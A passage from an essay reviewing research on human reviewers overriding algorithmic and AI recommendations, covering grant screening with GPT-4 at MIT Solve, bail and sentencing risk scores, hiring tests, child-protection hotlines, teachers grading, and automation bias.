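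Human ratings are particularly weak on open-ended tasks because people want different things. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer in a large set. The automatic scoring models that developers use in training matched human ratings less well where the raters' tastes differed most, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Training on such scores may push models towards one common idea of a good answer.

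Several findings don't fit this explanation, including Doshi and Hauser's. Their writers had no way to check whether a story was right, yet access to AI ideas made their individual stories more novel. An idea that is ordinary for a model can be unusual for the person who receives it. The stories were also similar to one another, which the lack of a check may explain.

The AI papers covered a narrower range of topics even though researchers can check many scientific AI tools against measurements, for example by comparing a protein's predicted shape with its real one. These checks apply to the tool's answers, but scientists choose the questions, and they seem to choose ones with plenty of data. A tool could therefore narrow the field even if its answers were entirely original.

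A checkable goal also does not guarantee variety or a new method. Training on checkable answers made one version of the Olmo 3 model settle on the dominant way of solving school mathematics problems. A proof checker accepts new methods but does not score them higher than familiar ones. The experts recognised much more of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof than of the Unique Games proof, though both passed the same kind of check.

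People also set the goals in the mathematical cases. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an AI proof of a theorem. He had proved a weaker form in 2016 and left the stronger one open, so the AI answered a question he had already stated precisely. None of these proofs tests whether AI can find a question worth asking, which is an open-ended task. Someone must also check that a precisely stated goal is the right one. In the Yang–Mills case, the computer check was valid, but the formal statement OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish the result it had announced, and the committee had to write stronger tests.

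Part of the gap may also arise because people don't always recognise good ideas that are unusual. Lean can confirm that a strange proof works, but people may reject an equally good and strange business plan and never see how it would have turned out. A shortage of known successes on open-ended tasks is therefore weaker evidence against AI than it appears.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the model and task the same and changing only the method of selecting answers. Researchers could ask a model for 1,000 programs that correctly sort a large file. Programmers would choose the 20 that look best, and a computer would time all 1,000 and choose the fastest 20. If checkable goals favour novelty, the fastest programs should differ more from published ones than the programmers' choices do. If the two groups are equally conventional, the model is not producing unusual programs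 that are also fast.

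## Whether human reviewers rescue unusual proposals

Organisations often hope that a human reviewer will see merit in an unusual proposal that software scores low because nothing in its past data resembles it. The reviewer can rescue such a proposal only if she is willing to back unusual proposals and keeps to her view after seeing the software's recommendation. Experiments with reviewers who had no AI provide evidence on her willingness, and an experiment with GPT-4 at a funding competition provides evidence on whether she keeps to her view.

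### How scientists score novel research

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school for research on endocrine (hormonal) disease. They recruited 142 researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. The proposals followed a standard format, and reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

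Slightly novel proposals scored higher, but very novel ones scored lower. According to a summary of the research by Innovation Growth Lab, a group that promotes experiments in innovation policy, each standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Among 150 proposals, that is about 7 places. If the school had money for 25 projects, a proposal that would otherwise have come 20th would drop to 27th and get nothing, while one that would have come fifth would still be funded. The 4.5 points are an average, and the penalty was probably larger for the most novel proposals, since they account for it.

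The penalty for novelty may not be a bias. Boudreau and colleagues could randomize the choice of reviewers but not the novelty of proposals, and they acknowledge that highly novel research may simply be worse on average. Nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out. According to Innovation Growth Lab, reviewers' doubts about feasibility explain only a minority of the penalty. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers tend to misjudge ideas from outside a field's established way of thinking. That explanation fits their data but is hard to prove without knowing the projects' outcomes.

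The reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals 1.1 points lower on a 10-point scale than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws. If an organisation sends unusual proposals rejected by its software to specialists, they may therefore be harsher than generalists. This doesn't make them worse judges, since specialists' rankings seemed to be more meaningful than those of larger, less expert groups, particularly for the best proposals.

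Adding more reviewers would not solve the problem either. Averaging their scores helps when they err in different directions, for example when one scores a novel proposal too low because she is tired and another scores it too high because he likes the topic. But if they all score it too low because it is novel, the average will also be too low.

### The MIT Solve experiment

The best evidence on what reviewers do after seeing an AI's recommendation comes from MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social enterprises. Its staff reject roughly half of all applications in a first screening, before outside judges read the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early version of a paper Lane, Boussioux and colleagues have since revised, describes an experiment on this screening stage. The experiment used 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 competition on fair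 access to healthcare.

Screeners check each proposal against five criteria and reject it if it fails any of them. Three are fairly objective: whether a prototype exists, whether the proposal addresses the competition's question, and whether it depends on technology. MIT Solve's staff regard the other two as subjective. These are whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside judge's time.

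Lane and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each criterion separately, showing it a proposal that had passed the previous year and one that had failed. GPT-4 generated an explanation and then a probability that the new proposal met the criterion. The researchers treated anything below 75% as a failure. The resulting recommendations were to pass 20 proposals and fail 28, 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

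The screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 community screeners, most of them business undergraduates. Each worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with written reasons. All could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. They made 3,002 decisions in total. The table shows how often they passed a proposal.

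| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 proposals) | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on objective criteria (11) | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on subjective criteria (17) | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Screeners passed 68% of all proposals without an AI recommendation, 62% with the recommendation alone, and 57% when it came with reasons. Across the two AI conditions, they were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than when they worked unaided. Experts' decisions shifted about as much as students' did.

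The written reasons made no clear difference to rejections on objective criteria, but on subjective criteria they led screeners to follow GPT-4 about 12 points more often. A screener can check in the application whether a prototype exists, but has no such check for whether a proposal deserves a judge's time. Screeners who received the reasons also spent no longer on each proposal, so any time they spent on the reasons left less for the application. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), attributes the extra agreement to how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across the criteria.

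GPT-4 generated the reasons for its verdict in the same way as any other text. They were not a record of how it had reached that verdict, so a fluent case for rejection is weak evidence that the rejection is right.

### Lenient reviewers and a strict system

Without a recommendation, screeners passed 78% of the proposals that GPT-4 passed and 76% of those it failed on subjective criteria. They therefore barely distinguished between the two groups. In interviews, screeners said they tended to give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when they saw no clear reason to reject it.

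GPT-4 was strict because people had instructed it to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion and had set the cut-off at 75%. The researchers chose that cut-off to match MIT Solve's aim of rejecting more than half of the applications, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. With a cut-off of 50%, GPT-4 might have passed many of the proposals that unaided screeners passed.

A lenient reviewer checking a strict system will overturn many of its rejections, including some mistaken ones, even if she has no special skill at judging unusual ideas. In signal detection theory, she may have a low threshold for objecting rather than high sensitivity. MIT Solve could get much the same effect by lowering the cut-off, without paying anyone to review the rejections.

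### How Lane and colleagues measured quality

The 2025 version reports that both groups with AI "outperformed human-only screening". No one knows which of the 48 projects will improve people's health, so performance was judged against other people's opinions. In a separate exercise, MIT Solve's judges each rated six randomly chosen proposals, and Lane and colleagues averaged the ratings each proposal received. A group of screeners counted as performing well if the proposals it passed had higher ratings than the ones it failed.

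The table shows that difference, calculated from the early version's regression results, which adjust for the screeners' expertise and confidence. Average ratings were roughly between 3.5 and 4.

| Judges' rating | No recommendation shown | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
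| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Screeners in both AI conditions separated the higher-rated proposals from the lower-rated ones better than unaided screeners did. The gap in innovativeness more than doubled, whereas we would expect it to shrink if the AI had pushed screeners towards dull proposals. The two AI conditions differed little by comparison, though screeners who saw the AI's reasons did slightly better on feasibility.

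There are three reasons for caution about these figures. The 3,002 decisions covered only 48 proposals, so a few unusual ones could strongly affect the averages. The judges may have shared the preference against very novel ideas that Boudreau and colleagues found, in which case a proposal could be too strange for the screeners, the AI and the judges alike. The comparison also shows augmentation rather than synergy, because screeners did better with GPT-4 than without it but might have done better still by adopting its list of 20 proposals unchanged.

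Lane and colleagues' findings on written reasons differ between versions of their paper. In the early version, screeners who saw only the AI's recommendation chose better proposals than those who also saw reasons or those who had no AI. In the 2025 version, both AI groups did better than unaided screeners, and reasons added nothing to quality. In September 2026, Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quoted the newest version as finding that recommendations alone improve decisions "whereas narrative explanations do not". It is therefore unsettled whether recommendations with reasons are better than no AI. In all three versions, reasons made screeners more likely to follow the recommendation but did not make their choices better than the recommendation alone did. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found, in a large experiment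 on classification tasks, that written reasons did not meaningfully improve accuracy over a bare prediction.

### Good proposals that GPT-4 failed

The newest version of the paper defines a "productive override" as a person recognising that a recommendation is wrong and departing from it. According to Wright, the paper concludes that written reasons suppress these overrides because screeners read persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. Screeners who saw reasons were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down more proposals that the expert panel thought should have advanced.

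In *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast from the French business school ESSEC, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for proposals that GPT-4 had failed but experts rated highly. Screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it about 80% of the time, while those who also saw written reasons overrode it 40% of the time.

That difference is striking, but it probably comes from very few proposals. GPT-4 failed 28 proposals, and screeners overrode 40% of those recommendations when they came alone and 35% when they came with reasons. If each proposal had about the same number of screeners, a 40-point fall in the override rate for three proposals would lower the overall rate by 4.3 points, which is nearly all of the 5-point drop. So either the halving comes from about three proposals, or the reasons made screeners more willing to override GPT-4 on the others. There is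 a slight sign of the latter for rejections on objective criteria, where the pass rate was 21% with reasons and 18% without, but that difference could easily be chance.

Evidence about highly rated proposals doesn't directly show what happens to unconventional ones. In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues say only that reasons "may" increase the rejection of promising unconventional proposals. To show this, they would need a measure of how unusual each proposal was, and evidence that reasons harmed unusual proposals more than equally good conventional ones. The innovativeness ratings in the early version don't support the warning, since screeners with reasons still favoured innovative proposals more than unaided screeners did. That average could hide two or three excellent, unusual proposals that everyone with reasons rejected. For now, the warning is a plausible hypothesis, while the finding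 that reasons increase compliance on subjective criteria is fairly solid, at least for this model and this kind of competition.

When screeners were shown written reasons for GPT-4's rejections, those who clicked around the application more were also more likely to override rejections on objective criteria. Lane and colleagues take this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may equally have gone looking for evidence to support their view.

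### What happened when MIT Solve used AI for real

MIT Solve later used an AI tool in its actual screening. According to its *Did AI Get It Right?*, the tool passes some applications, fails others, and sends those in between to a member of staff. Staff rejected most of these, from 59% in the economic category to 73% in health. Only 3% of this middle group reached the semi-final, and fewer than 1% became finalists or winners.

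The organisation also audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed on its own. Staff agreed with the tool on 70. Of the other ten, the tool had passed eight that staff would have failed, and failed two that staff would have passed. When staff looked at those two again, they decided that the tool had been right about one, and that the other had deserved to pass the screening but would not have reached the semi-final.

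The audit found no strong application that a person would have rescued, which is reassuring about ordinary applications. But an excellent and very unusual one might turn up only once in several hundred. If such cases made up 1 in 500 of the tool's decisions, a sample of 80 would have an 85% chance of containing none. The staff who carried out the audit may also have seen one and failed to recognise it.

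The audit gives another reason to distrust written explanations. In 53% of the applications that both staff and the tool rejected, staff thought at least one of the tool's stated grounds for failure was wrong. The mistakes mostly concerned how well the idea fitted the competition and how it used technology. Staff judged 63% of the tool's longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. A reviewer who looks for mistakes in the tool's reasons to decide whether to override it would therefore often object to a correct rejection.

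### Whether AI judges value novelty more than people do

If people mark down very novel work, a language model might judge it better. Few studies compare language models and people directly, and most recent research concerns whether AI and human judges are consistent, or whether AI can save experts' time.

Addis (2026) examines whether a model can rate creativity as reliably as expert judges. The test uses the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which several judges rate creative work independently and researchers check how closely the judges agree. But judges who agree may all undervalue a strange idea.

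The human ratings that AI is compared with can also shift. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) argue in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* that scientists' judgements of early ideas change over time. They collected 7,938 ratings from 63 researchers in six scientific departments over two rounds. A model's rating could therefore differ from a scientist's at first and match it later, even if the model had not changed.

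Some systems learn directly from human preferences. *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening* used 74,436 ideas from 153 contests for major advertisers. It combined a language model with a second model, trained on experts' past ratings and clients' final choices, and reduced the effort of evaluation by 28.4%. Most of the saving came from weighting the experts' scores to match what clients wanted, and little came from the language model's output. If the experts and clients had undervalued unusual advertisements, a system built this way would learn to undervalue them too.

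Nik Khah and Bahreini's tests of small models suggest that post-training does little to make a model favour predictable stories, but the tests had no human judges for comparison. People can also tell an AI what to look for. Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming In or Panning Out?* describes a pilot experiment in which evaluators receive AI recommendations that emphasise novelty and feasibility, either together or one after the other. It tests whether the order affects how novel the chosen solutions are.

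A more decisive study would have scientists and a language model score the same research proposals, measure the proposals' novelty separately, and fund some of those on which the scores differed. Without that funding, if the model scored novel proposals higher than people did, it would be unclear whether it was correcting a human bias or overrating them.

### Reviewers whose mistakes differ from the system's

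Suppose a foundation's software has rejected 1,000 novel proposals, 50 of which are worth funding. The foundation could have any of three reviewers check the rejections. The reviewers' results, which are invented, are below.

| Reviewer | Good proposals rescued | Poor proposals let through |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the software's preferences | 5 of 50 | 10 of 950 |
| Passes most things | 38 of 50 | 722 of 950 |
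| Has information the software lacks | 30 of 50 | 48 of 950 |

The reviewer who shares the software's preferences might be an excellent judge of ordinary proposals, and her few overrides would look careful. A third of the proposals she lets through are good, but 45 good proposals stay rejected because she undervalues the same kinds of proposal as the software. The lenient reviewer rescues the most good proposals, but 95% of what she lets through is poor, the same proportion as in the original pile. The foundation could do as well by drawing proposals from the pile at random. The third reviewer rescues 30 good proposals, six times as many as the first, and about 2 in 5 of the proposals she lets through are good. She can do this because her judgement depends on something other than what caused the software's mistakes. For example, she might have watched the prototype work, or know that an earlier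 project failed for a reason that no longer applies.

The people who review a system's output are often those whose past decisions it learned from, so they may make the same mistakes as the system. GPT-4 was given the MIT Solve staff's own past decisions as examples, but only one pass and one failure for each criterion. Its verdicts on subjective criteria had little in common with those of unaided screeners, so one could have corrected the other.

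But the screeners judged less independently once they saw GPT-4's recommendation. Of the proposals that GPT-4 failed on subjective grounds, they passed 76% when they didn't know its verdict, 56% when they did, and fewer than half when they also saw its reasons.

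## Overriding the system in courts, hiring and public services

In the MIT Solve experiment, researchers could compare overrides only with other people's opinions. Courts, employers and child protection agencies also let their staff overrule a score, and researchers can later observe the outcomes of some of their decisions, such as whether a defendant came back to court.

An override can help when the reviewer knows something relevant that the system doesn't. A bail judge may have read that a defendant threatened a witness, or noticed that his file lists another man's convictions. She may also care about a goal that the score leaves out, such as keeping a 19-year-old out of prison. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives faulty data and unusual facts as reasons to let a person overrule an algorithm.

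The same freedom can make decisions worse. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe a system as predicting from recorded facts, and a judge as predicting from those facts, her private information and noise. The noise, such as her tiredness or the defendant's manner, has little to do with risk. Her private information helps only if she can tell it apart from the noise, and prejudice may distort how she weighs all three. In one study they discuss, a model that imitated judges' decisions did better at preventing crime than the judges themselves, probably because it copied their usual habits without the day-to-day noise.

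Algorithm aversion can also lead to bad overrides. In one experiment in the same review, people who saw an algorithm's advice about a defendant changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. But ignoring advice is a mistake only if the advice is better than one's own judgement, and in the courts that is often unclear. One systematic review of six pretrial tools reported AUC values (a standard measure of ranking) between 0.64 and 0.73. If one defendant went on to miss court or face a new arrest and another did not, such a tool would give the first a higher score about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Judges could therefore correct many errors if they were able to identify them.

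### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and recommended detention only for those who scored 6. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, so it is fairly clear what counted as a good decision.

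A judge may override the algorithm because she ranks defendants differently, or because she wants to release more or fewer people. To separate these two reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they would compare the misconduct rate among those 80 with the rate among the 80 whom the algorithm ranks as safest. If she agrees with the algorithm's ranking and differs only in how many she releases, the two rates will be the same.

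The selective labels problem returns here because she may have detained some of the algorithm's 80. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues used these differences to estimate what would have happened if every such defendant had gone free. For example, if 12% of released defendants misbehave when judges release 80% of a group, and 13% do when judges release 90%, a straight line through these points reaches 14% at full release. Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumptions made about the detained defendants.

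With it, an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points). On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure is much less certain (standard error 14 points).

The overall numbers also suggest that experienced judges can do worse than chance. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved. If they had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have misbehaved. That would mean only about 9% of the people they detained would have misbehaved, a lower rate than among those they released. The margin of error on the 9% is wide, so this is only tentative evidence.

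The main result holds up reasonably well. It changes little when the researchers count only missed court dates, which depend less on policing than arrests do, or when they weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. When they relied less on the straight line, at least 87% of judges still did worse. In a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what judges want and found that at least 20% of the judges in another set of bail records made systematic mistakes. Because the 20% is a minimum, it doesn't contradict the 90%. I would not expect the exact share to carry over to other courts.

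### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. They were spread across strict and lenient judges, and they overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar scores. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group.

To test whether private information explained the gap, Angelova and colleagues trained models to imitate each group of judges using only the facts the algorithm also had. The two models performed almost identically, but the skilled judges did better than their model and the other judges did worse than theirs. The gap therefore seems to come from how the judges used information the algorithm lacked.

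All the judges had access to much the same private information. They usually decided before the hearing, from a report that also described the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns the pretrial services officer had. The less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct.

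The less skilled judges also reacted more to events unrelated to the case before them. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed. Usually, a different judge had released that defendant, so the arrest was not feedback on the judge's own decision. Across all judges, the release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 percentage points.

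About a third of the judges released white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct at more similar rates than the algorithm did. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, though they did not eliminate the racial gap. In a survey, the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the skilled ones put more on mental health, drug use and money.

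A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have trouble reliably identifying them. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so skill is real and fairly stable. But the estimates of each judge's skill are too imprecise, even with hundreds of cases per judge.

### When the score is too strict

In Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues ran their randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the judge's overrides of the tool followed a very similar pattern. The table compares the two places. The Dane County figures come from the hearings where the judge saw the recommendation.

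| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the tool recommended the stricter option | 16% | 35% |
| Strict recommendations that judges overrode | 54% | 48% |
| Lenient recommendations that judges overrode | 12% | 11% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the stricter option was detention in the city and cash bail in Dane County. The override rates are still close, but the conclusions about the tools are opposite. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, meaning demands for cash from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The trial gives only a range for the tool's own results, but that range was clear enough to support this conclusion.

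Counting both kinds of error, the judge clearly did better than the tool if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a new crime. At lower ratios, the data don't show which did better. The data showed no advantage for the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, an older open language model given the same facts about each person, was also harsher than the judge.

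I think much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they measure. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, which tests how well a tool ranks people. Ben-Michael and colleagues take the tool's cut-off as it is. A tool that ranks people well but recommends cash bail too readily would do well in the first study and badly in the second. A lenient judge would then improve on it without any special insight, as the lenient screeners could have improved on GPT-4's rejections.

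The Dane County judge may also simply have been good at the job. The published results use interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, all from one county.

Seeing the recommendation did not clearly improve the judge's overrides. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the recommendation was worth showing only when a defendant had fairly high scores for missing court and for committing a new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. That rule would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

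Seeing the tool did not significantly change the judge's accuracy for white or non-white defendants, or for men or women. Following it automatically would have raised the overall error rate for non-white defendants, while the result for white defendants was unclear. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that showing the tool seemed to widen the gap between how the judge treated men and women but had no substantial effect on racial differences.

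### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges can legally consider punishment and deterrence at sentencing, as well as the risk of reoffending, so a judge who departs from a risk score has not necessarily made a mistake. This makes sentencing decisions in Virginia harder to assess than the bail cases. In 2003 the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of certain felonies, mainly so that courts would send fewer low-risk offenders to prison.

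Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores, but this did not achieve the state's aim. They detected no overall fall in imprisonment and no gain in public safety. In the 2019 version of the paper, they also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

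According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a defendant's age, marital status, job and race helped to predict judges' departures from the recommendations. Age, marital status and job were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. Age matters most for evaluating the overrides, because young people are more likely to reoffend but many judges think they deserve more leniency. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) points out that young people's sentences would have become longer if judges had followed the tool. Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants from the effect of the score, but it probably harmed Black defendants.

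To estimate the effect of judges strictly following the risk scores, Stevenson and Doleac had to guess how people in prison would have behaved outside it. They assumed that each prisoner would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This addresses the selective labels problem less well than the method Angelova and colleagues used, because judges may have imprisoned some people for dangers that aren't in the records. The simulation would then understate the risk of releasing them.

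With that caveat, the simulation suggests that following the tool would have meant shorter sentences, fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending. The state's legislature would probably have accepted that trade-off. Whether the overrides were a failure depends on whether judges should have pursued the legislature's goal or their own idea of a just sentence, and data on reoffending cannot settle that.

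Judges' discretion seems to have done more harm in Kentucky, where officials introduced a pretrial tool to help more people avoid cash bail. According to *Ghosting the Machine*, judges rejected the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial gaps in release grew without any increase in total releases.

Some overrides may have more to do with blame than with information or prejudice. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation is less exposed if the defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants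 much more often just before standing for re-election, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the judges' extra overrides at other times seem to have reflected little useful knowledge.

### Exceptions to a job test

Employers who use a test to rank applicants often let managers make exceptions, such as hiring a mid-ranked applicant while a higher-ranked one is still available. If managers make exceptions because they know something useful, those who make more of them should hire better staff.

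*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who overrode the system's recommendations more often made worse hires on average, judged by how long those hires stayed in the job. Angelova and colleagues cite this result as a sign that discretion may make decisions less accurate.

Comparing managers avoids the selective labels problem, because length of stay is recorded for everyone they hired. But the comparison is fair only if the managers had similar applicants and similar jobs to fill. A shortage of good candidates in one town, for example, could lead a manager there to make many exceptions and also to lose many staff. Length of stay is also only one measure of a good employee, although it matters a lot in jobs where training is expensive and people often leave.

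### Calls to a child protection hotline

The most encouraging evidence about overrides comes from an accidental experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline that receives reports of possible child abuse and neglect. Call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports the agency should investigate. A technical fault had fed the system some wrong inputs, so some of the scores the screeners saw were too high or too low.

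The researchers later recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They could compare the score with details from the caller, so a low score for an alarming report could look suspicious.

This design mostly avoids the selective labels problem, because recalculating a score does not require knowing what later happened to the child. But a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family, and the study provides less evidence on whether screeners catch that kind of error. A fault that changes a score a lot may also be easier to notice than the ordinary errors of a working system.

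In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills report a field experiment in which child protection workers had access to a risk tool for a random selection of reports. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the workers had the tool. Hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency investigates a family, so the researchers could observe this outcome for every child. The result is good evidence that the tool improved the workers' decisions. By itself, it doesn't show that their overrides helped, because the experiment had no group in which the tool decided alone.

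### The same mark with two labels

Researchers can check every override of a school mark if they write an exercise with a known correct mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a checklist showing which were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was right and the fair mark was 2. The mark was labelled as a human colleague's for half of the teachers and as an algorithm's for the other half.

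Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one. In the harsh version, the average distance was 1.38 points with the human label and 1.58 with the AI label. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the distance with the human label. The unadjusted difference is about 14%. Teachers tended to correct an unfairly low mark less when they believed an algorithm had given it.

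In the lenient version, the label made no clear difference. The average distance was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so this result alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. However, a separate test on all the data showed that the effect of the label depended on the direction of the error.

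I find it more worrying that the marks were so far from fair under both labels than that the label made a difference. The error was about 1.4 points without the AI label, and the label added 0.3 points. The teachers had a checklist that practically gave them the answer, and many still stayed close to 5.

Deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap, so the results do not establish that these teachers are worse reviewers of AI than others. The difference between men and women was not significant.

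Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh AI marks because they thought the grader was competent. The evidence for this is weak. The teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. They also rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both versions, which does not fit the explanation well.

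Some teachers gave reasons unrelated to accuracy for overruling an AI mark, such as illness, learning difficulties and trouble at home. About three-quarters of those who expressed reservations raised moral objections of this kind. A teacher who raises a sick child's mark may be using private information about what the child can do, or pursuing a goal other than rewarding correct answers. Her mark would count as an error in the experiment either way.

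### Which overrides help

Having more information than the system does not by itself make a reviewer's overrides better. The bail judges all read the same kind of report, but for most of them the details the system lacked made little difference or did harm. The useful overrides relied on facts that predicted the outcome, such as an aggravating factor, rather than facts that merely looked suspicious, such as an out-of-state address. Without a record of outcomes, a judge has no obvious way to learn which facts are predictive.

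The hotline screeners and the teachers both faced scores that were plainly wrong, but the screeners often resisted them, while the teachers corrected them only partway. This is possibly because the screeners were deciding real cases that they had heard about from a caller, whereas the teachers were marking a single invented exercise for a survey. That explanation is a guess, since the sizes of the errors and the rules for overruling the score also differed. If it is right, experiments with invented cases may understate how well experienced staff review a system in their own work.

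The rate of overrides is a poor guide to their quality. Managers with higher override rates on the job test got worse results, but among the bail judges the rate made no clear difference. The direction of the overrides may be more informative. When most go the same way, as about 70% did in Dane County when the judge saw the recommendation, the organisation should first check whether the cut-off is wrong. Correcting a wrong cut-off frees reviewers to spend their time on cases where they have information that the tool lacks.

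The effect of overrides on different groups has to be measured separately in each place. Overrides widened racial gaps in Kentucky and probably in Virginia, while the more accurate bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had smaller gaps than the algorithm. An agency could therefore improve its average accuracy and still treat one group worse. In other places, perhaps including that city, the same few reviewers may be more accurate and also have smaller racial gaps.

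## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Like the Greek teachers, reviewers in other fields sometimes stay close to a wrong output even when they could correct it. This automation bias has several possible causes, and a remedy for one may not address another.

Suppose that software labels a recording of a patient's heart as normal when it contains a murmur, and a doctor then listens to it. She could end up agreeing with the software in several ways:

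- She listens less carefully because she already has an answer, and misses the murmur.
- She listens carefully but starts from "normal" and moves away from it too little, so she takes the murmur for background noise. Psychologists call this anchoring.
- She hears the murmur but decides that the software is more likely to be right than she is.
- The software supplies a written explanation of why the sound is harmless, and the explanation persuades her.

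Listening for longer would help a doctor who missed the murmur, but not one who heard it and then doubted herself.

A low catch rate doesn't prove that any of this happened. The murmur might have been so faint that the doctor would have missed it without the software too. Some of the best-known experiments don't measure how people judge without the system.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the standard example, from breast screening, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to categorise mammograms (breast X-rays) by how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

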